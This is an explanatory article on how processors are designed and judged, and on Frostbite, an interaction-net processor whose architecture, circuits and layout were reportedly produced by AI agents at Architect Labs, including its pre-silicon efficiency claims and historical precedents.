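# Frostbite and AI-driven processor design

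## How a processor is designed and judged

Frostbite is a general-purpose processor design that Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, announced on 18 November 2026. The company's *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) reports that AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) came up with the architecture, wrote the circuits, checked them and produced the final layout. It also reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of an unnamed conventional core, a figure that predates any physical chip. Knowing how people normally design processors, and what they can measure along the way, helps explain what the agents took over and what such a figure can mean.

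### Inside a processor

A processor runs a program as a long series of small operations, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another point in the program if a result is zero. The *instruction set* defines which operations software can use and exactly what each one does. Most PCs and servers use x86, phones use Arm, and RISC-V is an open standard that anyone may implement. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions from one particular set, so a program compiled for x86 will not run directly on an Arm chip.

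The *microarchitecture* is how the units, memories and control inside the processor are arranged to carry out the instruction set. Two chips with the same instruction set can run the same programs but differ several times over in speed and power. Most new processors change only the microarchitecture so that old software keeps working, but Frostbite changes the instruction set as well.

Nearly every modern microarchitecture has a *pipeline*. In the textbook five-stage version, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, executes it, reads or writes data memory if necessary, and writes the result back. While one instruction executes, the next is being decoded and the one after that is being fetched, so the processor can finish up to one instruction per clock cycle. Splitting the work into more stages allows a faster clock because each stage has less to do. The pipeline loses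 time when an instruction has to wait for a value it needs. It also loses time at a branch if the processor guesses wrong about which way the program will go, because it then has to discard the instructions it fetched after the branch.

Waiting for memory is the bigger problem. Main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles to return data, so processors keep recent data in *caches*, small fast memories close to the core. Caches take up a good part of a chip, and a chip with many cores needs extra hardware to ensure that every core reads the same value from the same address.

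Cores also differ in how many instructions they start at once, and in what order. An *in-order* core starts instructions in the program's sequence, and the simplest kind starts at most one per cycle. A *dual-issue* core can start two neighbouring instructions together if the second doesn't need the first's result and the hardware has a free unit for each. Any core that can start more than one instruction per cycle is *superscalar*, and dual-issue cores are at the low end of that range. An *out-of-order* core reads ahead through dozens of instructions, starts those whose inputs are ready, and then puts the results back into program order.

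In *Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores*, Fu, Tedeschi and colleagues (2025) compared a simple, a dual-issue and an out-of-order RISC-V core. They laid out all three for the same 22-nanometre manufacturing process with the same tools, and used the same test programs and surrounding system. Compared with the simple core, the dual-issue core completed 34.4% more instructions per cycle on average and took up 6% more area, while the out-of-order core completed 119.5% more and took up 75% more area. But on one program heavy in floating-point arithmetic, the dual-issue core was slower than the simple core, at 0.35 instructions per cycle against 0.47, because its extra arithmetic unit competed with the floating-point unit for a shared connection.

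### From specification to chip

Bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). The work goes through a series of stages, and the figures for speed, power and area become more reliable at each one.

Processor design starts with a *specification*, which lists the instruction set, the programs the chip should run well, the target clock rate, the power budget, and the chip's external connections. At this stage, the figures are only goals.

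Architects then build an *architectural model*, a program that imitates the proposed processor without describing its circuits. In *Architecture 2.0*, Janapa Reddi (2026) gives the example of an architect who wants to know whether a larger cache would help without hurting energy use. The architect picks a simulator and a set of test programs, tries a range of cache sizes and layouts, and measures how often the cache lacks the data a program needs. *Architecture Environments and Tool Interfaces* (2026), a chapter of the same book, gives typical times of milliseconds to seconds for a quick formula and minutes to days for a simulation that tracks every clock cycle. A good simulation estimates fairly well how many cycles a program will take, but the length of a cycle, the power and the area are still guesses. Frostbite's agents began with a 141-page document of requirements and estimates, which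 the company deleted after the first circuit code existed because many of the numbers were far off. Some were physically impossible, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026).

The next step is to write *RTL* (register-transfer level) code, which describes what the circuit does in every clock cycle. Simulating the RTL gives an exact cycle count for the core, though the count for a whole program still depends on what the engineers assume about main memory. RTL doesn't specify how long a signal takes to get through the gates, so the clock rate is still unknown.

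*Verification* is the work of showing that the RTL meets the specification. Engineers run test programs on the simulated circuit and compare each result with a trusted software model of the instruction set, and for some parts they use mathematical proof. Krishna and colleagues cite estimates that verification takes more than half of total spending. It takes this much because a single manufacturing attempt can cost tens of millions of dollars, and engineers can't change the wiring afterward. Verification checks whether the chip is correct and doesn't itself change speed, power or area, though a late bug fix may.

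*Synthesis* software then translates the RTL into a network of logic gates. Each gate has a known size and delay, so the designers can add up the gate area and estimate a clock rate. The wires have not been laid out yet, so the software has to estimate their lengths, and in modern chips wires account for much of the delay and power. Janapa Reddi and Tschand (2024) explain in *Week 12* that RTL that behaves correctly may still fail to synthesise, miss its clock target or be impossible to lay out.

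Physical design adds the wires that are still missing after synthesis. *Floorplanning* decides where the large blocks go, such as the caches. *Placement* finds a position for every remaining gate, often millions of them, and *routing* draws the metal connections. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) reports that evaluating one candidate layout properly with commercial tools takes many hours and sometimes more than a day. Automatic search at this stage therefore usually relies on quick substitutes, such as approximate wire length. A design that looked fine after synthesis can still fail because its wiring is too crowded or its supply voltage drops too far.

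Once routing is complete, engineers know the area exactly, but speed and power are still careful calculations. The calculated clock rate varies with temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation, so engineers compute it for several combinations of the three. The out-of-order core in the comparison by Fu and colleagues reached 1,718 MHz at −40 °C with fast transistors and a raised voltage, but the team used 1,300 MHz as its near-limit target when measuring area and power. To calculate power, engineers simulate the finished layout running a program, record how often each wire switches, and compute the energy used. This simulation is so slow that Fu and colleagues recorded only 30,000 clock cycles per program, about 33 millionths of a second at 900 MHz.

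The finished layout goes into a *GDS* file, which holds the shapes that the factory will print. Sending this file to the factory is called the *tape-out*. Months later the first chips come back, and engineers find out whether they work, how fast they run, how much current they draw and how much they vary from chip to chip. Engineers can measure speed and power directly only at this stage, and any earlier figures are called *pre-silicon*. Frostbite has reached the GDS file, and all its figures are pre-silicon.

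The reliability of a pre-silicon figure depends partly on the *process design kit*, the set of files that describes what a given manufacturing process can make. It contains electrical models of the transistors and rules for how narrow and how close together the shapes may be. It comes with a library of ready-made gates, which lists each gate's delay, power, outline and the places where wires may connect. A factory bases its own kit on measurements of its wafers and normally shares it only under a confidentiality agreement. Fu and colleagues used a kit of this kind from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries. An academic kit imitates a modern process without using any factory's secrets, so students and researchers can use it freely. The best known is ASAP7, which Arizona State University developed with Arm to resemble a 7-nanometre process. No factory makes chips with ASAP7, so a clock rate or wattage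 from it is a prediction about a hypothetical process, but comparing two designs that both use it can still be informative.

### Power, performance and area

Engineers refer to power, performance and area together as *PPA*. Higher power shortens battery life and requires more cooling, and area largely determines the manufacturing cost. Designers can usually improve one of the three by giving up some of another. For example, a designer who wants a higher clock rate can use faster gates, which draw more power, or split the pipeline into more stages, which takes more area.

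*Performance per watt* combines two of the three. It is the work done per second divided by the power drawn, and since a watt is one joule per second, it equals the work done per joule. Suppose one chip completes 100 tasks per second at 2 watts and another completes 60 per second at 0.6 watts. The first completes 50 tasks per joule and the second completes 100, so the second has twice the performance per watt but is 40% slower. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show how fast a chip is.

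It also depends on how hard the designers pushed the clock. The power that goes into switching is roughly

P = α · C · V² · f

where α is the share of the circuit that switches in a typical cycle, C its electrical capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock rate. Doubling f doubles the power but also doubles the work, so by itself it leaves the energy per task alone. But a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage or leakier transistors, and the voltage enters as a square. At the other end, a very slow chip wastes energy because its transistors leak current the whole time it is running. Fu and colleagues saw both effects: as they raised the target clock rate, the energy efficiency of all three cores first rose and then fell. The ranking changed too. Above a target of about 500 MHz the large out-of-order core did more work per joule than either in-order core, against the common belief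 that such cores are wasteful, because the simpler designs were by then straining towards their limits. Anyone comparing two processors on performance per watt has to ask what clock rate each was designed for.

### Averaging the results

No single program represents all software, so designers test with many. In May 2026, SPEC, the industry body behind the standard processor tests, released a new suite of 52 programs drawn from real applications, including a compiler and a Python interpreter (SPEC, 2026). Designers usually calculate a ratio for each program, comparing the new chip with the old one, and then average the ratios. The type of average they choose can noticeably affect the result.

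If a new chip runs one program 4 times as fast as the old chip and another a quarter as fast, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the ratios is (4 + 0.25) / 2 = 2.125, so the new chip seems to be more than twice as fast. But measuring the old chip against the new one gives ratios of 0.25 and 4, which have the same mean, so the old chip also seems to be more than twice as fast. The *geometric mean* avoids this contradiction. It is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* ratios, which here is √(4 × 0.25) = 1 whichever chip comes first. It also gives less weight to a single unusually large result. For ratios of 1, 3 and 9, the arithmetic mean is 4.33 and the geometric mean is 3. Fleming and Wallace (1986) recommended the geometric mean for this kind of ratio in *How not to lie with statistics*, and it has become the convention.

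However, the geometric mean can hide a large difference in total running time. If the old chip needs 1 second for the first program and 100 seconds for the second, the new chip needs 0.25 and 400 seconds. The new chip then takes about four times as long to run both, but the geometric means are equal. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a course page from Northeastern University, includes a textbook case in which two computers tie in the same way although one runs the pair of programs 9.1 times faster. The textbook's preferred remedy is to measure a real workload and weight each program by how often people run it. A processor that nobody uses yet has no real workload to measure, so its average depends heavily on which programs its designers chose.

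### What AI has taken on so far

AI was first applied to the late stages of this process, then to progressively earlier ones. In April 2020 Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google presented a system that learned by trial and error to place the large blocks of a chip, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2021. Commercial design software adopted related methods to tune the settings of synthesis and layout tools. By 2023 Synopsys, which sells such software, had reported its first 100 commercial tape-outs using one of these products. Language models then began to write circuit code. In March 2026 the startup Verkor presented VerCore, a complete but simple RISC-V core that an agent had designed from a 219-word requirements document through to a layout file. In August Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that its system designed and verified from a specification by two human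 architects. In November agents designed Frostbite's architecture as well, although people still picked the 25 test programs that defined what the chip should be good at.

People draw different conclusions from this progression. Architect Labs holds that agents can invent architectures that people would have struggled to find, and that every class of chip will change as a result. A more conservative view is that AI helps most when engineers decide the architecture and use the software to improve the parts. Sceptics accept no such gain until someone has compared it fairly and others have reproduced it. *Architectural Claims and Design Loops* (2026) gives a similar rule, that a generated design proves nothing until its makers name the workload, the baseline, the constraints and the evidence.

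## How Frostbite computes

Frostbite has a new instruction set, whereas VerCore, the core that Verkor's agent designed, uses RISC-V, so Verkor's agent only had to implement operations that people had already defined. Frostbite's instruction set is built on *interaction nets*, a way of representing programs that Lafont (1990) introduced in a paper of the same name. An interaction net is a graph, rather than a list of instructions in a fixed order like a conventional program. It runs by replacing connected pairs of nodes with small pieces of new graph until no replaceable pair is left. A processor can replace many pairs at the same time without changing the answer, so the model suits a chip made of many small units.

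### Nodes, ports and rules

Every node in a net has a symbol, which identifies its kind, and a fixed number of connection points called *ports*. One is the node's *principal port* and any others are *auxiliary ports*. *An Implementation Model for Interaction Nets* (2015) gives the standard definition, in which a symbol of arity *n* has *n* auxiliary ports. Wires join ports in pairs, and each port can have only one wire. Ports without a wire are *free*, and a net connects to anything outside it through them.

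Two nodes whose principal ports share a wire form an *active pair*, and only active pairs can change. Each combination of two symbols has at most one *rule*, which gives the piece of net that replaces the pair. The replacement must have the same free ports as the pair so that it can connect to the rest of the net. Each replacement counts as one *interaction*.

Addition is a good first example. A node Z, with a principal port and nothing else, represents zero. A node S, with one auxiliary port, represents one more than whatever number hangs from that port, so 2 is S(S(Z)). A third kind of node, Add, has its principal port towards the first number, one auxiliary port towards the second number and another towards the place where the result should go. It needs two rules:

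- When Add faces S, the S moves to the result side and Add now faces whatever was behind it. In arithmetic, (*x* + 1) + *y* = (*x* + *y*) + 1.
- When Add faces Z, both nodes disappear and the second number connects straight to the result. In arithmetic, 0 + *y* = *y*.

Adding 2 and 1 takes three interactions:

| Interaction | Active pair | Net afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Add(S(S(Z)), S(Z)) |
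| 1 | Add and S | S(Add(S(Z), S(Z))) |
| 2 | Add and S | S(S(Add(Z, S(Z)))) |
| 3 | Add and Z | S(S(S(Z))), which is 3 |

The first S of the answer is ready after one interaction, before the addition has finished. A second Add node that adds 1 to this sum can start on that S while the first Add node is still running. Computing (2 + 1) + 1 this way takes seven interactions but only five steps, because two interactions happen at once in two of the steps. The *critical path* is the longest chain of interactions in which each must wait for the one before it, and here its length is five.

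### Why the order makes no difference

Each node has one principal port with one wire, so it can belong to only one active pair at a time. Rewriting a pair removes only its own two nodes. It can't break up another active pair or change which rule applies there. *Compiling Process Networks to Interaction Nets* (2016) adds that no rule can copy or erase a large part of the graph in one step, so interactions can't interfere with each other.

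This property is formally called strong confluence, or the one-step diamond property. As doc.surf's *interaction nets* states it, if a net *c* can turn into *c*₁ or *c*₂ in one step, then both of those can turn into the same net *c*′ in one more step. Applying this repeatedly shows that every order of rewriting that finishes reaches the same final net in the same number of interactions. A poor scheduling choice can therefore waste time, but it can't produce a wrong answer or add interactions.

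Ordinary parallel programs have no such guarantee. If two threads each add 1 to a variable that holds 5, each may read the 5 before the other has written its result. Both then write 6, and one addition is lost. Programmers prevent this with locks, which make one thread wait for the other, and mistakes with locks are a common source of bugs. An interaction net has no variable that two parts of the program can both change.

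### Copying, erasing and compiling

The guarantee depends on *linearity*, which means that every value in a net is used exactly once. If a program uses a value twice, the net needs a node that copies it, and if the program doesn't use a value, the net needs a node that erases it. Copying takes place one node at a time. When a copying node faces an S, the rule produces two S nodes, one for each copy, and moves the copying node on to whatever was behind the original. Copying or erasing the number *n* takes *n* + 1 interactions. Doubling 1,000 by copying it and adding the two copies therefore takes 2,002 interactions.

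Lafont (1997), in *Interaction Combinators*, proved that a system with three node types and six rules is universal, meaning it can perform any computation. One type is an eraser with no auxiliary ports, and the other two have two auxiliary ports each. Two nodes of the same type cancel out, and any wires attached to them join up. Two nodes of different types copy or erase each other. Arithmetic would be slow this way, so working systems also let a node carry an ordinary binary number. Adding 1,000 to a number then takes a handful of interactions instead of 1,001.

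Architect Labs uses Vine, a language that resembles the programming language Rust and compiles ordinary-looking programs to nets, so programmers don't have to draw the nets themselves. The compiler has to make every use of a value explicit, including the copies. But Hacker News user tromp pointed out that the most direct translation of the lambda calculus, the theory of functions behind many programming languages, into nets changes the meaning of some programs. Translations that work for every program exist, but they are much more complicated.

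### How much can run at once

Architect Labs shows how much parallelism a net exposes with the puzzle of placing five queens on a five-by-five board so that none attacks another. A C++ program tries one position at a time and backs up when it gets stuck, while the interaction net for the same search explores many branches at once. The net takes 3,183 interactions and has a critical path of 262 steps, so on average about 12 interactions are ready at each step.

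A bound that the mathematician Richard Brent published in 1974 turns these two numbers into an estimate of running time. Let *W* be the total number of interactions, *D* the length of the critical path and *p* the number of tiles, Frostbite's identical processing units. Assume that every interaction takes one step and that tiles exchange data without delay. Then the time *T* satisfies

T ≤ (W − D)/p + D

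To see why, we can sort the interactions into *D* levels so that each level needs only the results of earlier ones. A level with *w* interactions takes *p* tiles *w*/*p* steps, rounded up, which is at most (*w* − 1)/*p* + 1. Adding up this bound over all the levels gives the formula. The computation also needs at least *W*/*p* steps on *p* tiles, and at least *D* steps however many tiles there are.

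| Tiles | Fewest possible steps | Most steps needed | Speed-up over one tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,183 | 3,183 | 1 |
| 4 | 796 | 992 | 3.2 to 4 |
| 16 | 262 | 445 | 7.2 to 12.1 |
| Unlimited | 262 | 262 | 12.1 |

Four tiles would be busy most of the time, and sixteen would be busy between 45% and 76% of the time. Beyond sixteen, extra tiles would soon be useless for this puzzle. A larger board would have more branches to explore and could use more tiles.

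The speed-ups compare several tiles with one tile running the same net, so they don't measure Frostbite against a conventional core running the C++ program. One interaction may do more work or less work than one conventional instruction, and it may take several clock cycles. The calculation also leaves out the time real tiles spend waiting for data from each other.

### Tiles, memories and scheduling

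Frostbite has 16 tiles in a four-by-four grid. Any machine that runs interaction nets repeats the same loop. It takes an active pair from a list of waiting pairs, reads the two nodes, finds the rule for their symbols, writes the replacement nodes and reconnects the outside wires. If this brings two principal ports together, it adds the new pair to the list. Because each interaction involves only a few nodes, a small unit with its own memory can run the whole loop.

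Architect Labs argues that single ownership lets data stay in small memories next to the tiles that use it, though Frostbite still has some shared memory behind those memories. For its benchmark comparison, the company used a *quad*, which Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* as a two-by-two group of tiles with four nodes of level-3 cache. A quad measures 0.792 square millimetres in a 7-nanometre process, so the four quads of the full grid would cover about 3.2 square millimetres. The design reached 800 MHz at synthesis but 500 MHz in the final layout.

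Frostbite's tiles share work without a central scheduler. According to PC Format's *AI zaprojektowało zupełnie nowy procesor* (2026), each tile first does its own work and, when it runs out, can take some from neighbouring tiles. If the neighbours have nothing to spare, it powers down. This matters for efficiency as well as speed. In the five-queens example, 16 tiles would stand idle for at least a quarter of the time, and would waste much of the energy the design is meant to save if they kept drawing full power while they waited.

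This kind of scheduling is called *work stealing*. TechSpot reports that the feature appeared during the design process without anyone asking for it, but the technique is decades old. Warren Burton and Ronan Sleep described a version in 1981 for running functional programs on a network of processors. In the 1990s Cilk, a parallel programming system from MIT, made it popular in software. Its developers Robert Blumofe and Charles Leiserson proved that if idle processors steal from others chosen at random, the expected running time for a broad class of programs is at most *W*/*p* plus a constant multiple of *D*. Apart from the constant, that is as good as Brent's bound.

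Frostbite's tiles steal only from their neighbours, so this proof doesn't directly cover them. Stealing from a neighbour needs only short wires, which saves energy, but work spreads more slowly. If tiles can take work only from those beside, above or below them, work that starts in one corner of the grid has to move six times to reach the opposite corner. A program that produces short bursts of parallel work could finish a burst before distant tiles receive any of it.

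### What the chip can leave out

In most languages, any part of a program may read or change a shared variable. The compiled instructions that a conventional core runs don't list which later steps need which earlier results, though the programmer's code contained this information. An out-of-order core needs extra circuitry to recover these dependencies while the program runs, which takes area and power. Frostbite doesn't need this circuitry because the wires in a net already show what depends on what.

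This saving can't explain the efficiency gain that the company reports, though, because the reference core in its comparison is an in-order design, which has no out-of-order machinery to remove. Any advantage over that core must come from something else, such as the extra parallelism, the lower-power memory system or the idle tiles that power down.

Frostbite can also do without the *cache coherence* hardware found in conventional multicore chips. When one core changes a value, this hardware has to find any copies in other cores' caches and update or invalidate them. If every value has a single owner, there are no other copies to find. On a conventional chip, the messages multiply as cores are added, and each core may have to wait for a reply from the far side of the chip. *inet processor*, an undated proposal for a chip based on interaction nets, identifies shared memory as a basic obstacle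 to large-scale parallelism.

However, neighbouring interactions still need some coordination. Two active pairs can share an auxiliary wire, and if two tiles rewrite the pairs at once, each will try to reconnect its own end of that wire. HVM2, a software system that runs interaction nets on ordinary processors, handles this with atomic operations, which are memory updates that no other thread can interrupt. Frostbite needs some equivalent, though this is a much smaller problem than keeping a whole chip's memory consistent.

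### What it costs

The most obvious drawback is copying. On a conventional chip, a thousand tasks can read the same table, and each core's cache fetches the parts it needs. In a pure interaction net, only one task can hold the table at a time, so the program must either copy it for each task or pass it from one task to the next. The five-queens search does some copying because each branch needs its own record of where the queens stand. This takes little work for a five-by-five board but would take a lot for a large database.

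Large arrays are awkward even with only one user. A conventional core can read any element with one load instruction. A net built only from small nodes has to store the array as something like a tree, and reaching one element in a balanced tree of a million takes about 20 steps. Designers can avoid this by adding special operations for blocks of memory, but they must then ensure that two tiles never change the same block at once. Three of the company's test programs follow a standard parallel benchmark suite at one sixty-fourth of its usual size, so they are a weak test of how well Frostbite handles large arrays.

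Graph rewriting also creates memory traffic. A conventional core can keep the intermediate results of a calculation in registers, which are tiny stores next to its arithmetic units, and reuse them without accessing memory. An interaction reads two nodes and often writes new ones. In HVM2, a node with two auxiliary ports takes up 8 bytes. When two such nodes copy each other, they leave four, so the machine reads 16 bytes and writes 32 before doing any arithmetic. With small local memories, each access takes less time and energy, but the number of accesses stays the same.

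Nodes that are neighbours in the graph can also be far apart in memory. When a tile steals an active pair from another tile, the pair's wires may lead to nodes that are still in the other tile's memory, so each steal can cause more traffic later. Whether a pair is worth stealing depends on how much work comes with it, and a pair that leads to only one or two further interactions hardly is.

Mackie and Sato (2016) observed in *Parallel Evaluation of Interaction Nets* that certain nets are sequential and gain nothing from parallel evaluation. The addition above is one of them. Adding 1,000 to another number in unary takes 1,001 interactions, and each has to wait for the one before, so 16 tiles are no faster than one. Changing the language doesn't help if the algorithm itself is sequential. SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint of a file and is one of the company's test programs, processes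 data in rounds that each need the previous round's result. On long sequential computations like this, Frostbite's speed depends mainly on a single 500 MHz tile.

### Earlier machines

Computer designers have tried to move away from sequential processors for about half a century. In *Network of Microprocessors*, Mago (1976) complained that all known ways of adding logic to a single processor gave rapidly diminishing returns, and explored a network of small processors instead. Architect Labs gives much the same reason for Frostbite.

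*Dataflow* machines were one early answer. Jack Dennis and colleagues at MIT developed the idea in the 1970s, and the University of Manchester had a working machine by 1981. A dataflow program is a graph of dependencies in which each instruction runs as soon as its inputs arrive, so the machine needs no fixed order. Much of the hardware's work was matching inputs that belonged together, and large arrays were hard to handle because the model, like interaction nets, had no natural place for data that changes. Out-of-order cores later adopted the dataflow principle on a small scale. *OR-1 dataflow CPU sketch*, a hobbyist's plan for a new dataflow machine, argues that designers gave up useful ideas in the 1990s because conventional processors had taken over the market.

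TRIPS, a research chip from the University of Texas at Austin, revived dataflow in 2006. Each of its two processors had 16 execution units in a four-by-four grid, the same arrangement as Frostbite's tiles. The compiler grouped instructions into blocks of up to 128, and within a block each instruction specified which others would use its result. In 2009 the team compared TRIPS with Intel's Core 2 by counting clock cycles. TRIPS was about three times as fast on simple programs optimised by hand, but the Core 2 was faster on most of the standard SPEC programs, which the compiler had translated automatically. The hardware could exploit parallelism when the code exposed it, but the compiler often failed to expose enough. Vine's compiler must also expose enough parallelism, although it starts from a language that keeps the dependencies visible.

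*Graph reduction* machines are closer relatives. They also store a program as a graph and simplify it step by step, usually to run functional languages, in which code doesn't change shared variables. GRIP, which Simon Peyton Jones and colleagues built at University College London in the 1980s, combined many ordinary microprocessors with special memory units that handled the shared graph. Banach and Papadopoulos (1997) recount that one language for the Flagship machine, from the same decade, allowed very general graph rewriting. Its designers had to restrict the rules drastically to ensure that parallel runs gave results that some one-at-a-time order could also have produced. Lafont's interaction nets have severe restrictions from the start, so this guarantee holds for every program.

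Matthew Naylor and Colin Runciman at the University of York built the Reduceron (2010), a single core with special hardware to speed up graph reduction. They implemented it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Several memories worked in parallel, so the core could read and write many parts of the graph in the same clock cycle. It completed 0.55 function calls per cycle on average. The Reduceron was an early approach to the memory-traffic problem, and like Frostbite it relied on small memories close to the logic.

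HVM2 has since shown that interaction nets can make good use of highly parallel hardware without a special chip. Its developers measured 400 million interactions per second on one thread of an Apple M3 Max processor and 5.2 billion on 16 threads, 13 times as many. On an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card with 32,768 threads, they reached 74 billion, or 185 times the single-thread figure. If interactions in the two systems were of similar size, a 500 MHz Frostbite tile would need to finish four every five clock cycles to match the single Apple thread. That is a demanding rate, but the tile is far smaller than an Apple core and should use much less power.

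The idea of building a general-purpose processor around interaction nets was already public when Architect Labs presented Frostbite. Eight days earlier, on 10 November 2026, Tendrils Compute, the Cambridge startup behind Vine, had announced $30 million in funding for one. Chaturvedi (2026) reported in *Tendrils Raises $30 Million in Seed Funding Led by Benchmark* that the company plans a chip with thousands of parallel cores. Architect Labs recommends an essay by Tendrils as an introduction to the subject. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026), the four-person company had not yet published any benchmarks or a tape-out date. Architect Labs has publicly presented a finished layout and results for 25 programs.

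## The case that AI agents can invent processor architectures

People had proposed processors based on interaction nets before Architect Labs presented Frostbite, so the most unusual thing about the design is the agents' part in it. Architect Labs expects agents to transform every class of chip, from server processors to network switch chips.

Two university dropouts of about 20, chief executive Ebrahim Hussain and Aaditya Subedi, founded Architect Labs, according to 凤凰网's *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage. In June 2026 they announced $24 million in seed funding, led by Kindred Ventures. They want to design chips for companies that have no design team, an aim that The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M to let any company design its own AI* compares with TSMC's manufacturing of chips for companies that have no factory. StorageNewsletter's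 *Architect Labs Raises $24M Seed to Democratize Custom Chip Design* credits Architect Labs' staff with more than 80 tape-outs between them at earlier employers, including Google and Intel.

### Why change everything at once

A large chip company usually has separate teams for the compiler, the microarchitecture and the physical layout, and the instruction set is a fixed agreement between the software and hardware teams. Such agreements let hundreds of people work without constantly consulting each other, but they also rule out any improvement that needs two teams to change something at the same time.

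In an example with invented numbers, a conventional compiler and core together do 1 unit of work per joule, and a compiler and core designed for interaction nets would do 2.

| | Conventional core | Interaction-net core |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional compiler | 1 | Programs don't run |
| Interaction-net compiler | 0.5 | 2 |

If only the compiler team switched to nets, efficiency would halve, and if only the hardware team switched, its chip would have nothing to run. Neither team would therefore have reason to switch alone, although both would gain by switching together. Agents allowed to edit the compiler, the instruction set and the circuits in one step can try the bottom-right combination directly.

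People can make such jumps too. The TRIPS and Reduceron projects designed new hardware together with compilers for it, but each attempt took years of work, so researchers could make only a few. The company's argument is therefore mainly about reducing the work each attempt takes. If agents can do that, designers can explore combinations that nobody previously had time to try.

*Redwood* (2026), the company's paper on an earlier chip, also argues that faster design would reduce guesswork. Architects settle a chip's design years before it ships in volume, but the AI models it will run change within months. This uncertainty leads them to add general-purpose features as a hedge, and new models may still fit the finished chip badly. With a design cycle of days, they could wait until they knew the workload and leave out much of the hedge. Manufacturing would still take months, so some guesswork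 would remain.

In a statement published by SiliconANGLE (2026), Hussain said companies would have to restart the whole design process from first principles to get these benefits, rather than force agents into workflows that weren't built for them.

### Redwood

Architect Labs first tested its approach in public with Redwood, an AI accelerator that it announced on 27 August 2026. Redwood is meant for robots, drones and other devices that must run AI models on little power. It consists of a grid of units for matrix and vector arithmetic, connected by an on-chip network.

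Two human architects wrote a high-level specification. The AI system then produced everything below it in under two weeks, including the performance model, the RTL, the test environments and the formal proofs. It also wrote the firmware (the chip's built-in control software) and the kernels (the routines that do an AI model's heavy arithmetic).

Architect Labs reports that every block reached over 95% code and functional coverage. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests exercised at least once, and functional coverage is the share of situations on a checklist that the tests reached. Neither measures whether the design's outputs were correct. The same AI system generated both the design and its test environments, so it could have misread the specification the same way in both. The company's better evidence is that it found no bugs in the first version it moved from simulation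 to hardware.

That hardware was an AMD Versal FPGA, not a manufactured Redwood chip. The company calls Redwood "deployed" because a small version, Redwood Nano, runs on the FPGA at 250 MHz and answers requests to models such as Llama and Qwen one at a time. This is a demanding test of whether the circuits work, because a model with billions of parameters needs billions of operations for every word it produces. But the FPGA's speed and power use are a poor guide to those of a manufactured Redwood, because reconfigurable circuits are slower and use more energy than fixed ones.

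The company therefore had to estimate those figures by using the FPGA measurements to project how Redwood would perform in Samsung's 8-nanometre process. It compared the result with a real Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano. The projected chip has 1.75 times the throughput at about 47% less power, or 3.4 times the performance per watt. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, notes that an Nvidia software upgrade had already raised that product's peak from 40 to 67 trillion operations per second. Redwood's projected lead may thus depend on which version the company measured. The analyst Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project a prototype and a projection, but finds it a useful look at how designing hardware and software together could change the industry.

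*Redwood* describes the work as having "no human intervention below the specification", which still allows for extensive human changes to the specification itself. The system could turn a changed specification into rechecked, running hardware within 48 hours, except for whole-chip runs, which took as long as the commercial design software needed. At that pace, a team could try about 180 versions one after another in a year. 凤凰网 reports that the two architects drew up and refined the overall plan. If they refined it after seeing how earlier versions performed, they could steer the design closely without writing any RTL.

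Agents from other developers have also produced large accelerators from limited starting material. In *AIChipBench* (2026), a set of chip-design tasks for agents, the accepted designs for one AI model added a median of 34,300 lines to the supplied interfaces and arithmetic parts. The engineers' own version had 31,884 lines. As with Redwood, people had already decided much of what the agents should build.

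### From test programs to a layout

With Frostbite, the company handed the architecture to the agents as well. People still chose the test programs, and grouped them by how each program exposes its work:

- many independent pieces at once
- rounds of parallel work
- long sequential chains
- branches that depend on the data
- recursion, in which a routine calls itself on smaller parts of a problem

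Each group had a search set, which the agents could use for tuning, and a held-out set for the final evaluation. In the sequential group, for example, the agents could tune on SHA-256 and a signal filter, but Huffman coding, a compression method, was held out. The company later added five more practical programs to the held-out set, bringing the total to 25. One was a Kalman filter, which can estimate a moving object's position from noisy measurements.

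The agents then went through research papers and existing benchmarks, and built Python models to compare broad architectural ideas. Such a model might calculate how many operations a program needs, how many can run at once, and how far the data has to travel.

The agents used these comparisons to settle on one concept, which they described in the 141-page proposal. It covered the programming model, the main blocks of the chip and the *runtime*, which manages a program while it runs, along with the experiments and constraints behind them. Deleting the proposal after the first RTL made sense, because an agent that finds an impossible figure in a project's main reference document may well base its design on it. The agents' estimates on paper were evidently unreliable, and the design depended on tools that could prove them wrong.

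A proposal in English can also be ambiguous. The sentence "An idle tile takes work from a neighbour" doesn't specify which neighbour the tile tries first, how much work it takes, or what happens when two idle tiles try the same neighbour at once. One agent working on the runtime and another writing RTL could each choose a reasonable answer and pass their own tests, but produce parts that fail when combined.

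Faisal reports that the team built its own specification language, called ASL, to avoid this problem. Frostbite's system model, Arcmodel, is written in it. The approach has a precedent in human design, since Arm already publishes its instruction set in a machine-readable language that is also called ASL. Such a language is especially useful when many agents work in parallel, because they all need to interpret the specification the same way.

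Swarms of agents then proposed changes to the design, working in separate *worktrees*, which are copies of a project's files that let several agents edit the same part without overwriting each other's work. According to TechSpot, the agents tested each change on a fast software model of the whole chip, probably Arcmodel, because a change can help one tile and hurt another. For instance, if idle tiles take larger batches of work, they request work less often but may leave neighbouring tiles idle.

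The company considered 58 ideas and kept 37. Each idea can be either in or out, so there are 2⁵⁸ possible combinations, or about 290 million billion, and the agents can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. If they judged each idea once, against the design at the time, they may have rejected some that would have helped later and kept some that later changes made useless.

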